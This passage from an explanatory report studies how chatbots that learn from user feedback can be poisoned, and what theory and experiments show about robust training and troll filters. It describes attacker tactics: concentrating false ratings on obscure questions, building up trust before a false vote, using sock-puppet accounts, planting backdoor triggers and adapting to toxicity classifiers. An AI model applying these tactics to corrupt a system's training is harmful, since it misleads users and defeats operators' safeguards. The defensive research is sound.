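A false note influences only the conversations in which the agent retrieves it, whereas altered weights are used every time the model runs. But a note that states a false rule would probably still have an effect after the operator switched to a new model, since rules written by Claude helped Mistral Large. If the operator trained the new model on conversations the note had already distorted, the error could enter its weights too.

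## What theory says about a hostile minority

The experiments tested attacks that researchers had thought of, so a defence that stops those attacks might still fail against a better one. Theorists instead try to prove limits that hold whatever the attacker does. They usually start from a model called ε-contamination, in which honest people supply most of the reports and an attacker decides what goes in the rest. The attacker's share of the reports is ε (epsilon), which in a learning loop is the poisoning rate.

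### Means and medians

Suppose an operator summarises users' reports by their mean, and a report can be any number. If 99 honest reports average 5 and an attacker reports 1,000,000, the mean becomes about 10,005. A single attacker can therefore move the mean as far as they like. The same report moves the median (the middle value in order of size) only from the 50th honest report to halfway between the 50th and 51st. Even if 10 per cent of all reports are hostile and enormous, the median rises only to about the 56th percentile of the honest ones. Once half the reports are hostile, attackers can move the median as far as they like too.

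Restricting ratings to the range from −1 to 1 limits how far hostile ratings can move the mean. A hostile rating can differ from an honest one by at most 2. If a share ε of the ratings is hostile, they can therefore move the mean by at most 2ε, which is 0.02 when 1 per cent of the ratings are hostile.

The median can be less stable than the mean when people can only vote up (1) or down (−1), because it then depends only on which side has the majority. Suppose 988 honest users split 499 to 489 in favour of an answer, and 12 hostile users vote against it. The mean falls from 0.010 to −0.002, while the median jumps from 1 to −1. Medians work best when reports are spread along a scale, unlike votes from thumbs-up buttons.

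### A small share overall can be a large share on one question

The limit of 2ε applies to the average over all ratings, but an attacker can aim every hostile rating at one question, as in the earlier example of the obscure company. Suppose a service collects 10,000 honest ratings and 100 hostile ones. The hostile share is about 1 per cent, so the overall mean can move by no more than about 0.02. But if only 5 of the honest ratings concern the targeted question, the hostile share there is 100 in 105, or 95 per cent. If the 5 honest users all reject a false answer and the 100 hostile ratings all approve it, the answer's mean rating is 0.90. Taking the median would not help, because most of the ratings for that question are hostile.

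*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version of this argument for systems that learn from recorded rewards. Suppose the data cover d cases. However the operator divides the data among them, at least one case receives no more than 1/d of it. An attacker who controls a share ε of all the data and concentrates it on that case raises the hostile share there to about d × ε. With 50 cases and 1 per cent of all the data, the attacker would supply about half the data on that case.

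The operator then sees high rewards for an option about which little else is known. Either the option is good or the rewards are false, and the data look the same in both cases, so any rule for deciding between them will be wrong in one case. Collecting more data doesn't help if the hostile share stays the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in the worst case, no method can be robust once d reaches 1/ε.

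A chatbot's position is somewhat better because the questions it receives are partly related. What honest users teach it about one aircraft maker may carry over to another. In the theory, d is the number of independent features that determine the reward, and this may be far smaller than the number of possible questions. What honest users teach helps least on a subject that has little connection to anything they discuss, such as an invented animal.

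### Learning from corrupted comparisons

Preference tuning through a reward model is more complicated than averaging votes. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for a version of it. The paper assumes an attacker who inspects a finished dataset of comparisons and can change the answers, the labels or both in a share ε of them.

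The basic method fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that are least plausible under the model, refits it on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The system then learns to behave well according to that model. When the data are patchier, it prepares for the worst reward model still consistent with the evidence. The error is the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour, as judged by people's true preferences.

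How the error grows with ε depends on coverage, meaning how well the honest data represent the choices the system might make. Under uniform coverage, the comparisons vary enough in every respect that affects people's preferences for the operator to estimate the effect of each one. The error then grows almost in proportion to ε. Under two weaker kinds of coverage, which mainly require good data on what the best system would do, the proven rates are the square root and the fourth root of ε. The following values leave out constants and the effects of problem size, so they show how the rates compare, not how large the error would be:

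| Corrupted share (ε) | Linear: ε | Proven near-linear rate | Square root | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The near-linear rate is ε × exp(√log(1/ε)), which is much better than the square-root rate when corruption is very rare but close to it at 1 per cent. If an operator removes enough hostile data to cut ε to a quarter of its value, the error is divided by four under a linear rate but only by two under a square-root rate.

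A conversational system does not meet these assumptions, partly because users choose what to talk about, which makes coverage uneven. In the illustration above, the targeted question accounts for 0.05 per cent of the honest ratings, while about 1 per cent of all ratings are hostile. Even with full coverage, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee becomes empty when ε exceeds a measure of how much data there is on the least-covered feature. Setting aside implausible comparisons could also backfire on the targeted question, because the 5 honest ratings would look implausible once the model has fitted the 100 hostile ones.

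The theory also treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, whereas a chatbot's reward model is a neural network that learns its own features from data. The theory does not yet cover such models. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extended the results to several systems learning together in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, and again got a near-linear rate with uniform coverage and a square-root rate with less coverage. They kept to linear rewards partly because they knew of no robust estimation method for comparisons beyond a family of relatively simple statistical models. Other work, including *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tries to build protection into DPO itself.

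The operator must also know ε, or an upper limit on it, to decide how much data to set aside. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can adapt to an unknown ε without full coverage. The BlenderBot 3 measurements don't give ε, because they are counts of rude conversations, not false ratings.

The guarantees protect honest users' preferences, which may differ from the operator's stated values. If users sincerely reward flattery, ε is zero, and even a perfectly robust method will teach the chatbot to flatter them.

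### When the system learns as it goes

The results so far concern offline learning, which uses a dataset collected in advance. A chatbot that learns from its users helps determine its future data, because people react to its answers. This is closer to online learning, in which a system changes its behaviour while it gathers feedback.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), studied an attacker in this setting who can intercept comparisons and change their results. The attacker leaves comparisons alone when they involve the behaviour the attacker wants, and makes every other behaviour look worthless. As the system chooses the target behaviour more often, the attacker needs to change fewer comparisons, so in the team's simulation the number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of interactions. The simulated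 program, which moved around an 11-by-11 grid, learned to move down, the worst of its five options.

Their defence compares each behaviour with a fixed reference many times and then raises its average score a little, so that the system keeps trying options an attacker may have talked down. If the attacker can change at most C of the m honest results for a behaviour, an average score of s becomes

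s + (C ÷ (C + m)) × (1 − s)

With C at 10 and m at 90, a score of 0.2 rises to 0.28 and a score of 0.8 rises to 0.82. Low scores rise more, but the ranking stays the same. In the simulation, the defended program chose the best move about 97.72 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as an ordinary program that nobody attacked.

By the paper's formula and settings, that result required about 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour the program queried, and the attacker could change fewer than one in a million of them. Chatbot users rarely rate an answer even once, so an operator could not collect repeated comparisons on this scale. The defence also has to know C. Yang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can defend against an attacker who can change any number of results for a single behaviour.

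*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need repeated comparisons. The system receives one comparison per interaction, and the attacker can flip at most C labels in total. The system gives less weight to comparisons involving kinds of behaviour it has little data on, because a false label can do the most damage in those cases. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the method had consistently lower losses with this weighting than without it.

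The proven extra loss is proportional to C, the number of poisoned labels rather than their share of all labels. The average damage per interaction therefore shrinks with continued honest use if the attacker stops after a fixed number of false labels, but not if the attacker keeps adding them at a steady rate.

The guarantee is weaker for an operator who cares mainly about rare, very bad outcomes. If the operator wants to improve the worst 1 per cent of outcomes instead of the average, the part of the bound due to false labels becomes 100 times larger, and the part due to ordinary noise becomes 10 times larger. The weighting may also have a drawback for chatbots, because honest corrections on unusual subjects would count for less. As with the other methods, the operator has to supply an upper limit on C.

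### How much an attacker has to add

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who adds invented comparisons to an honest dataset until the trained system closely matches a chosen target. For both DPO and training through a reward model, they calculated a number of additions that would be enough, and this number grows with the size of the honest dataset. Every honest comparison may pull the system away from the target, so the attacker may have more to offset as the honest dataset grows.

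Yang and colleagues, in their work on swapped labels, cite this result as showing that the additions must grow in proportion to the dataset. The theorems are weaker than that, because a number of additions that is always enough may be far more than the attacker needs. Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum for DPO, but its formula subtracts the number of honest comparisons. If the distance between the target and the starting model contributes 1,000 to the formula and there are 10,000 honest comparisons, the minimum is −9,000, which rules nothing out. They acknowledge that the minimum is informative only when the target is far from the starting model or the honest dataset is small. The theorems therefore leave open whether misleading a system by injection requires a large poisoned set.

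If honest data already lead to the target, the attacker in Nika and colleagues' analysis doesn't need to add any. The theory therefore doesn't conflict with the experiments in which a few hundred examples were enough, even setting aside the difference between changing a system's whole behaviour and planting one response.

Yang and colleagues' analysis helps explain the cases in between. In their simplified version of DPO, the number of labels an attacker must swap is at least

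pull of the honest data against the target ÷ (2 × β)

where β is the operator's setting from the DPO formula. Suppose the pull is 20 and β is 0.1, so the attacker must swap at least 100 labels. Adding a million comparisons that neither favour nor oppose the target leaves that minimum at 100, while adding comparisons that oppose the target raises it. That would explain why a narrow false claim can take less poison than general rudeness, although this is an inference from a formula for swapped labels, and a real attack may take more than the minimum.

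### Users who lie to get their way

Some users give false feedback to make the chatbot suit them, not to cause damage. They exaggerate to outweigh everyone else. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats such people as voters. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

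An example in the paper shows how a user can gain by lying. In chatbot terms, suppose one user cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest reports, the total is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a system that maximises the total chooses A. If the first user pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the system chooses B. The first user's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other user's falls from 0.5 to 0.

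Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can do almost unlimited harm to one existing method. The liar exaggerates a preference about a feature that affects nobody's real satisfaction, which steers the system towards answers that everyone else dislikes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k people giving feedback, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. For 100 people, that is 1 per cent, and even unlimited data would not improve it. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which here implies that a rule nobody can profitably manipulate must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. That person may want what everyone else hates, and the two options may be worthless to everybody. Strategyproof methods don't always lose this much,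 but none can avoid such a loss in every case.

Pessimistic Median of MLEs gets around the impossibility result by restricting the problem and leaving people a small incentive to lie. The method estimates separately how much each person values each feature, and how uncertain that estimate is. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that makes the person's recorded choices most probable.) It then takes the median across people for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

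Suppose three people's true weights for brevity are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the median is 0.5. If the third person claims a weight of 100, the median stays at 0.5, whereas the mean would jump from 0.53 to about 34. The third person can move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.5, which moves it further from the 0.9 they want.

The method requires every combination of features to be achievable. A chatbot would have to be able to make its answers warmer or more detailed without making them longer. Real answers involve trade-offs between such features, so a chatbot would often fail to meet this requirement.

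The remaining incentive to lie shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings per person, so four times as many ratings halve it. The loss in quality has two parts, which grow roughly as

√(d ÷ k) + k × √(d ÷ n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of people and n the number of ratings each person gives. The first part is the cost of using a median instead of the average, and it falls as more people take part. The second comes from estimating each person's preferences separately and rises with the number of people. If the number of people doubles, each of them must give four times as many ratings to keep it level. Public chatbots have the opposite kind of data, with many users who each give few ratings. Even if everyone wants the same thing, the factor of k in the second part remains.

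Kleine Buening and colleagues mention other proposals that pay people to report truthfully, but consider payments impractical in many real settings. A strategyproof method also cannot identify a user who truly wants something harmful, because such a user has no reason to lie and the method treats their honest vote like any other.

### False accounts

All these limits become much less useful if one person can easily open many accounts. An operator may know that 1 per cent of the public is hostile without knowing what share of the ratings is. Against 10,000 honest users with one vote each, an attacker needs 102 accounts to control just over 1 per cent of the votes and 1,112 to control just over 10 per cent. On a question that only 5 honest users have rated, 6 accounts are enough for a majority.

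The guarantee of honest reporting has the same weakness. In the example with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the third person could not gain by exaggerating. But if they open two more accounts and report their true weight of 0.9 from all three, the reports become 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. That person has then raised the median from 0.5 to 0.9 without lying.

The theory usually counts fake accounts toward a limit on how much the attacker can interfere. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) studies systems that learn from clicks which items to show first, and likens its attacker to fake users who can interfere in a limited number of rounds. Its learner doesn't need to know the limit in advance, but the guaranteed performance still worsens as total interference grows, and more accounts allow more interference.

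An operator can limit how many ratings each account contributes, but this only increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. The protection depends on how much money, time or identity checking an extra account requires, and on how many of the attacker's accounts the operator can recognise as belonging to the same person. The formulas above don't provide these quantities. A service that requires no account, like the one that collected WildChat, can use little more than IP addresses to recognise repeat users.

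## Experiments on filtering users and messages

An operator who suspects that some feedback is hostile can try to find and remove it before training. Some filters check each message separately, others assess each user by everything they have sent, and a few chatbots rely on other users to object. How well a filter works depends largely on what it compares the feedback with. If it learned what is normal from the same feedback it is filtering, it may keep the attacker's data and remove honest users' data.

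### Judging messages and judging users

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a test for comparing these approaches. The test uses users' labels to train a small classifier of 128 million parameters, rather than a chatbot, to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. An operator could use such a classifier to screen a chatbot's replies or its training data.

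In each run, the classifier learns from 200 messages, with about 10 from each user. Half the data come from helpers, who label honestly, and half from trolls. The researchers then test it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 100 of them unsafe. The error rate gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Crowdworkers wrote the messages for an earlier project, but the users and their false labels are simulated. Each run includes one of six kinds of troll:

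- An ordinary troll swaps the label 80 per cent of the time.
- A "master" troll does the same with messages that are hard to classify.
- A lazy troll labels at random 80 per cent of the time.
- A "safe" troll marks everything safe.
- An "unsafe" troll marks everything unsafe.
- A "gaslight" troll sends only subtly unsafe messages, for example ones without swear words, and marks them all safe.

Per-message removal splits the training data into several parts. The software trains a model on all the parts but one, uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeats this until every message has a prediction. It then deletes each message whose label contradicts the prediction. The software holds a part back each time because a model can memorise the labels it trained on, including false ones.

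Per-user removal uses the same predictions but calculates how often they contradict each user. If the rate is too high, the software deletes everything that user sent. A combined method first deletes everything from the worst users and then deletes doubtful messages from everyone else.

The researchers also tried a softer method that gives each message x a trust score:

trust = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the user's other messages)

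Here f(x) is the probability that the held-back prediction gives to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The setting α determines how much the message itself counts. Suppose a message scores 0.4 and its sender's other messages average 0.2. With α at 0.5, its trust score is 0.3, so a filter with a threshold of 0.35 removes it. The same message from a user whose other messages average 0.9 scores 0.65 and stays. With α at 1, the score ignores the user's record. (A remark in the paper says this happens at 0, which contradicts its own formula.)

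The table shows the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering:

| Defence | Helpers only | Ordinary | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Per-message removal | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Combination | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
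| Soft trust score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The combination removed most of the damage done by ordinary trolls, cutting the error rate from 31 to 12 per cent. A single contradicted label may be an honest mistake or a poor prediction, but eight contradictions in ten messages are hard to explain that way. Deleting users entirely worked less well on its own because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Even perfect removal could not restore the original error rate of 4 per cent, because it left the classifier with less data.

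The combination found 83 per cent of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but these made up only 54 per cent of what it deleted. Losing that much good data was worthwhile when half the users were trolls, but it would be harder to justify on a service where nearly everyone is honest.

An attacker can also exploit the filter's use of a user's record. They could label nine messages honestly, earn an average of 0.9, and then submit a false label that scores only 0.1. With α at 0.5, the false label has a trust score of 0.5 and passes easily. SafetyMix's trolls didn't build up trust this way. An attacker could also open a new account for each vote, which would leave the filter with no past scores to average.

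### When the filter learns from the trolls

Gaslight trolls made the filters do harm. The error rate was 21 per cent with no defence and 28 per cent with the combination.

The filter measures agreement with a model trained on the other users' labels, and has no independent way to identify unsafe messages. About 10 per cent of the messages in the original collection are unsafe. If that also holds for the helpers' 100 or so messages, they include about 10 correctly marked unsafe, while the trolls contribute about 100 unsafe messages marked safe. Ju and colleagues point out that the data contain no correctly labelled examples of the subtle kind.

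A model trained on these data will tend to predict "safe", which agrees with the trolls and contradicts helpers who correctly report something unsafe. Per-message removal found only 12 per cent of the trolls' examples, and 71 per cent of the data it deleted was honest. This can't be the whole explanation, because per-user removal had the highest error rate of all, even though it deleted only troll data in this setting and caught 63 per cent of it. Ju and colleagues don't explain that result.

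An operator can also receive unsafe material marked as good when no one has planned an attack. For example, Liu and colleagues found chat logs in which users praised jailbroken replies.

An operator could avoid the problem by comparing feedback with a small set of labels it trusts. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests this approach on preference data. The researchers swapped 4.17 per cent of the labels in a public dataset to favour sycophantic answers, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result. An influence function estimates how each training label affects the model's errors on a separate set of unbiased comparisons. A label that increases those errors is suspect, however many users agree with it. The trusted set still has to cover the fault in question, so a set with no examples of flattery is little help in finding votes for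 flattery.

Ju and colleagues' test on real messages also used an outside standard. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, in 81 conversations, was a good response. These users had not labelled their own messages, so the filter relied on scores from an existing safety classifier trained on other data. It identified bad messages more accurately when it also considered the average score of the user's other messages. An ambiguous remark is more likely to be hostile if its author has just sent five insults. In this test, the researchers did not train a chatbot on the messages that passed the filter.

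### What filtering contributed to BlenderBot 3x

Meta used some of these methods to train BlenderBot 3x on conversations and votes from the public website. When Xu and colleagues left out the votes of users who often contradicted the reward model, its agreement with crowdworkers rose from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. That closed only about a sixth of the gap to the reward model trained on paid labels, which reached 88.8 per cent. Adding the remaining votes to the paid labels raised that figure to 89.2 per cent.

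The reward model probably contributed more than the filter, because it could label the roughly 96 per cent of bot messages that had no vote. Training then made replies labelled good more likely. For replies labelled bad, it shifted probability from each token to another that was plausible under the model at that point.

The team tried different sources of labels on a version of the bot with 3 billion parameters:

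| Added training data | Replies the reward model rated good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the bot wrote | 84.2% |
| Bot messages labelled by users' votes | 85.1% |
| Bot messages labelled by a reward model trained on users' votes | 89.5% |
| Bot messages labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% |

The full reward model had also learned from crowdworker labels and safety datasets. The same model scored the bots, which favours those trained on its labels.

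Human judgments of the full-size, 175-billion-parameter bot are better evidence. Crowdworkers rated 85.3 per cent of BlenderBot 3's replies good. This rose to 88.7, 90.9 and 94.4 per cent after one, two and three rounds of training. The share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent. Members of the public also liked more of the new bot's replies (3.47 per cent, compared with 2.12) and disliked slightly fewer.

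For this training, Meta discarded replies labelled good if the user had sent unsafe messages in the conversation. Xu and colleagues compared successive rounds of training, not versions with and without this filter, so their results don't show how much it helped. The filter probably removed some useful data, since crowdworkers had agreed with four-fifths of the likes in hostile conversations. The crowdworkers' final test also used only conversations that seemed safe, so it doesn't show how the bot behaved when users provoked it.

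Experiments with the smaller bot suggest that rewarding good replies would not have been enough. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent after training with the full reward model. The team then replaced unsafe replies in the training data with a polite suggestion to change the subject. This raised the share to 99.4 per cent, but the bot also began changing the subject in harmless conversations, and the reward model rated only 39.7 per cent of its replies good. The team solved most of this problem by varying the suggestion to mention the topic and training the bot not to use it in safe conversations. The bot then gave safe replies 99.6 per cent of the time, and the reward model again rated 90.4 per cent of its replies good.

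### Toxicity filters and attackers who adapt

Weeks and colleagues, whose attacks on chatbots that learn by imitation are described earlier, also tested three defences that use a toxicity classifier. The first removed toxic examples before training. The second also screened the trained bot's replies. The third kept the toxic examples but labelled them so that the bot could learn the difference. All three nearly stopped an attacker who made no effort to avoid them, although the team's own classifier had an advantage because it had learned from similar abuse.

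The defences became much less effective when the attacker adapted to the classifier. Filtering both the training data and the replies remained the most effective. A filter trained on one kind of abuse missed many examples of other kinds, so an attacker might succeed by choosing a kind the operator had not anticipated. Backdoors were easier to stop than general toxicity, because removing most of the poisoned examples can break the link between a trigger and an insult, while even a few remaining insults can keep a bot generally toxic.

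Members of the same group later looked for a defence that would work with an imperfect classifier. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 40,000 examples, of which 12,000 were toxic. The model gave toxic replies to 50.8 per cent of toxic test messages, compared with 8.8 per cent after training on clean data. When they deleted the training examples that their best classifier flagged, the rate fell only to 28.2 per cent. Even a filter that caught nine in ten toxic examples would leave 1,200 of them, about 4 per cent of the remaining data.

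Replacing a flagged reply worked much better than deleting it. Replacing every flagged reply with the same stock sentence cut the toxic share to 0.9 per cent, and using considerate replies that another model wrote to fit each conversation cut it to 7.1 per cent. This may be because replacement gives the bot a good answer to learn from, while deletion leaves it with fewer examples of how to answer an insult. A further round of DPO, which trained the bot to prefer the replacements to the toxic originals, reduced the two figures to 0.2 and 1.2 per cent.

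The results still depended on which classifier was used. When the team used an older OpenAI moderation service with the tailored replies, 15.4 per cent of the bot's answers were toxic even after the DPO step, a higher share than with clean data.

Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the adaptive attack by Weeks and colleagues. Without a defence, the bot gave toxic replies to 54.8 per cent of toxic messages. The two-stage filter reduced this to 18.1 per cent and Optimus to 0.6 per cent.

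### False claims in polite language

A toxicity filter can't stop an attacker from teaching a chatbot something false in polite language. The filter estimates whether a text is offensive or dangerous, but "this fund lost money last year" and "this fund made money last year" are equally polite. Detecting the false one would require a stored record of the fund's results or a way to look them up. A vote gives the filter even less information, because a thumbs-up looks the same whether the answer is true or false.

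Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that larger language models have not removed this difficulty. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, two word-based filters caught none of the poisoned dialogues. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety model from Alibaba, rejected only 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of them.

Flagging unusual examples has not worked well either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters of this kind on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Each filter flagged the most unusual 2 per cent, roughly the share that was poisoned. Most filters caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

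Another idea is to delete the examples that a model finds hardest to learn, on the theory that poison conflicts with the rest of the data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) found that this did not help against an attack that trained a model to refuse certain requests. Deleting the hardest half of the data removed 48 per cent of the poison, about what random deletion would achieve. Refusing is easy to learn, so the poisoned examples did not stand out.

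Judging users looks more promising for ratings, at least when the bad votes come from carelessness. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones choose at random. Their formula for the chance that a user picks the stronger model is

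½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 90 per cent of the time, a half-attentive one 70 per cent, and a careless one 50 per cent. The operator can therefore estimate attentiveness from a user's record without checking any individual answer.

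Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 votes each and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on votes from the most attentive 80 per cent. In four comparisons, the filtered model beat the untuned one 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 67 per cent for a model trained on every vote. The gain ranged from one to six percentage points. The best cut-off depended on how many users were careless, because a filter that was too strict left too little data. The method did not help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then had the same record.

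The formula does not account for hostile users. Someone who always chose the worse answer would pick the stronger model less than half the time, and the formula cannot produce that rate with η between 0 and 1 when μ is above one half. An operator could extend the formula to detect such people, but an attacker could avoid detection by voting carefully on every pair except those about the target.

### Letting users report bad lessons

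Other users may recognise a bad response that a classifier misses. Safebot, a research chatbot, learns responses that users explicitly teach it and asks later users to help remove the bad ones. In *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, Chkroun and Azaria (2018) tested an early version with four people. One taught it 52 responses, most of them offensive, and another objected when the bot used them. The last person tried to teach it two offensive responses, and Safebot refused one.

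*A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021) describes a later, larger trial with 192 participants. If a user objects to a reply, for example by saying "Watch your language!", Safebot asks whether the reply was offensive or just unrelated. It deletes unrelated replies and moves offensive ones into a separate store. When a user tries to teach it a new reply, Safebot looks for the stored sentence with the most similar meaning. If that sentence is in the offensive store, Safebot rejects the new reply, so attacks that users report can help it recognise later ones.

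Trolls could also abuse this system by reporting good replies. Safebot therefore counts how often it has used each reply without objection, subtracts 10 for each complaint, and investigates only when the count reaches zero. For example, it would investigate a reply with 25 uses only after the third complaint. Each user can add only one sentence to the store of offensive sentences, which limits how much a false accuser can distort it.

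The trial gives only weak evidence that this works. The researchers invited participants to play a malicious user, but only 16 did. In the second phase, 52 people talked to Safebot and 47 to a version that did not investigate complaints. Safebot's users correctly identified nine offensive replies and five unrelated ones, and found the conversation more interesting and enjoyable. But they rated its language as more offensive, at 2.11 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.74. This difference could be due to chance. Chkroun and Azaria suggest that Safebot's users spent more time discussing offensive replies, and report that Safebot became less offensive over time while the other bot became more offensive.

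Safebot's method also works better against insults than falsehoods. Users can object to a false claim only if they know it is false, and each time nobody objects, the count protecting the claim goes up. Storing a false claim could also block its correction, because "the pharmacy opens at eight" and "the pharmacy opens at nine" have very similar meanings.

### What filters cost honest users

When SafetyMix contained no trolls, most of the removal methods raised the classifier's error rate from 4 per cent to 5 or 6 per cent. These averages don't show whose feedback is removed most, and people who write in a dialect, belong to a minority or have good reason to complain may lose more of theirs than others.

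*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. But it flagged only about half as many harmless requests in Jamaican English as in standard American English, and another filter missed toxic requests more often in Jamaican and African American English.

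Filters can also flag text more often when it mentions certain groups of people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined web sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 43.6 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The same model accepted more than 99 per cent of the poisoned dialogues, although Stranisci and colleagues used a stricter setting that also counted "controversial" text as unsafe.

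Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the web sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that the training-data filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate may be lower.

Giving a model a better definition may not solve the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. None reliably matched the judgments of annotators from those groups, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Explaining the difference between reclaimed and hostile use in the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

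These studies concern image requests, web pages and social media posts, but an operator might use similar classifiers to screen feedback. Filters that compare users with each other could add a different bias. Cai and Li's basic method assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often. If that model is no better in a particular language, attentive speakers of that language will choose it about half the time and look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest addressing this by grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

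The filter could also remove justified complaints. Suppose a model trained on past votes gives a flattering answer an 80 per cent chance of being good. A user who votes it down gets a score of 0.2 for that vote. If the user objects to flattery every time, the average score of their other votes is also 0.2, and the filter with a threshold of 0.35 removes them all. In a case like GPT-4o's, it could discard the complaints that would have warned the operator.

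Human review can recover some of this feedback, especially if the reviewers know the dialect or community. Stranisci and colleagues asked their reviewers, two students, to consider the harm of removing a text as well as the harm of keeping it. The students agreed 85 per cent of the time, so an operator would still need a way to settle disagreements. Reviewing only flagged items also misses any poison that the filter accepts.

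An operator could give doubtful feedback less weight instead of removing it. If a vote with a trust score of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a vote, an unusual but honest user keeps some influence. An attacker does too, because 100 false votes with that score would still count as 30, enough to outweigh five honest votes on an obscure subject. Biased scores would also still do harm. If one group's trust scores averaged 0.6 and everyone else's 0.9, members of that group would have a third less influence on average.

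SafetyMix included a related method that keeps every message but blends the user's label with the model's prediction. It left the error rate at 4 per cent when everyone was honest and at 21 per cent with gaslight trolls, so in both cases it avoided the harm that removal caused. Against ordinary trolls, however, it reduced the error rate only from 31 to 24 per cent, while combining user and message removal reduced it to 12 per cent.

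## Experiments on training that resists bad feedback

Filters miss some hostile feedback and discard some honest feedback, so researchers have also tried changing the training to make bad data less harmful. Some methods limit how much false labels can change the model, or learn from what a user's reply says instead of from a vote. Others add safety examples, let a second model reject bad examples, or train the model on the operator's values directly. In the experiments below, only the methods that limit the effect of false labels were tested against a simulated attacker.

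### Limiting the effect of false labels

A loss function is the quantity that training tries to make small, such as the DPO formula given earlier. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* changes how DPO adds up its loss, to protect against an attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected answers in up to K comparisons. It uses the simplified form of DPO from the same researchers' work on attacks, in which swapping a label acts like an arrow with a fixed length and direction. The length is

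impact of a swap = β × distance between the features of the two answers

This distance is the same whichever answer the label favours, so the operator can calculate the impact without knowing whether the label is true. Swapping the label has little effect if the two answers are nearly identical, but it can have a large effect if they are very different.

The first version of the defence, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons with the highest impact. It does not try to work out which labels are false. It only ensures that any false labels left in the data are among the less damaging ones. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one ranked r among the top K a weight of

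exp( −(K + 1 − r) ÷ τ )

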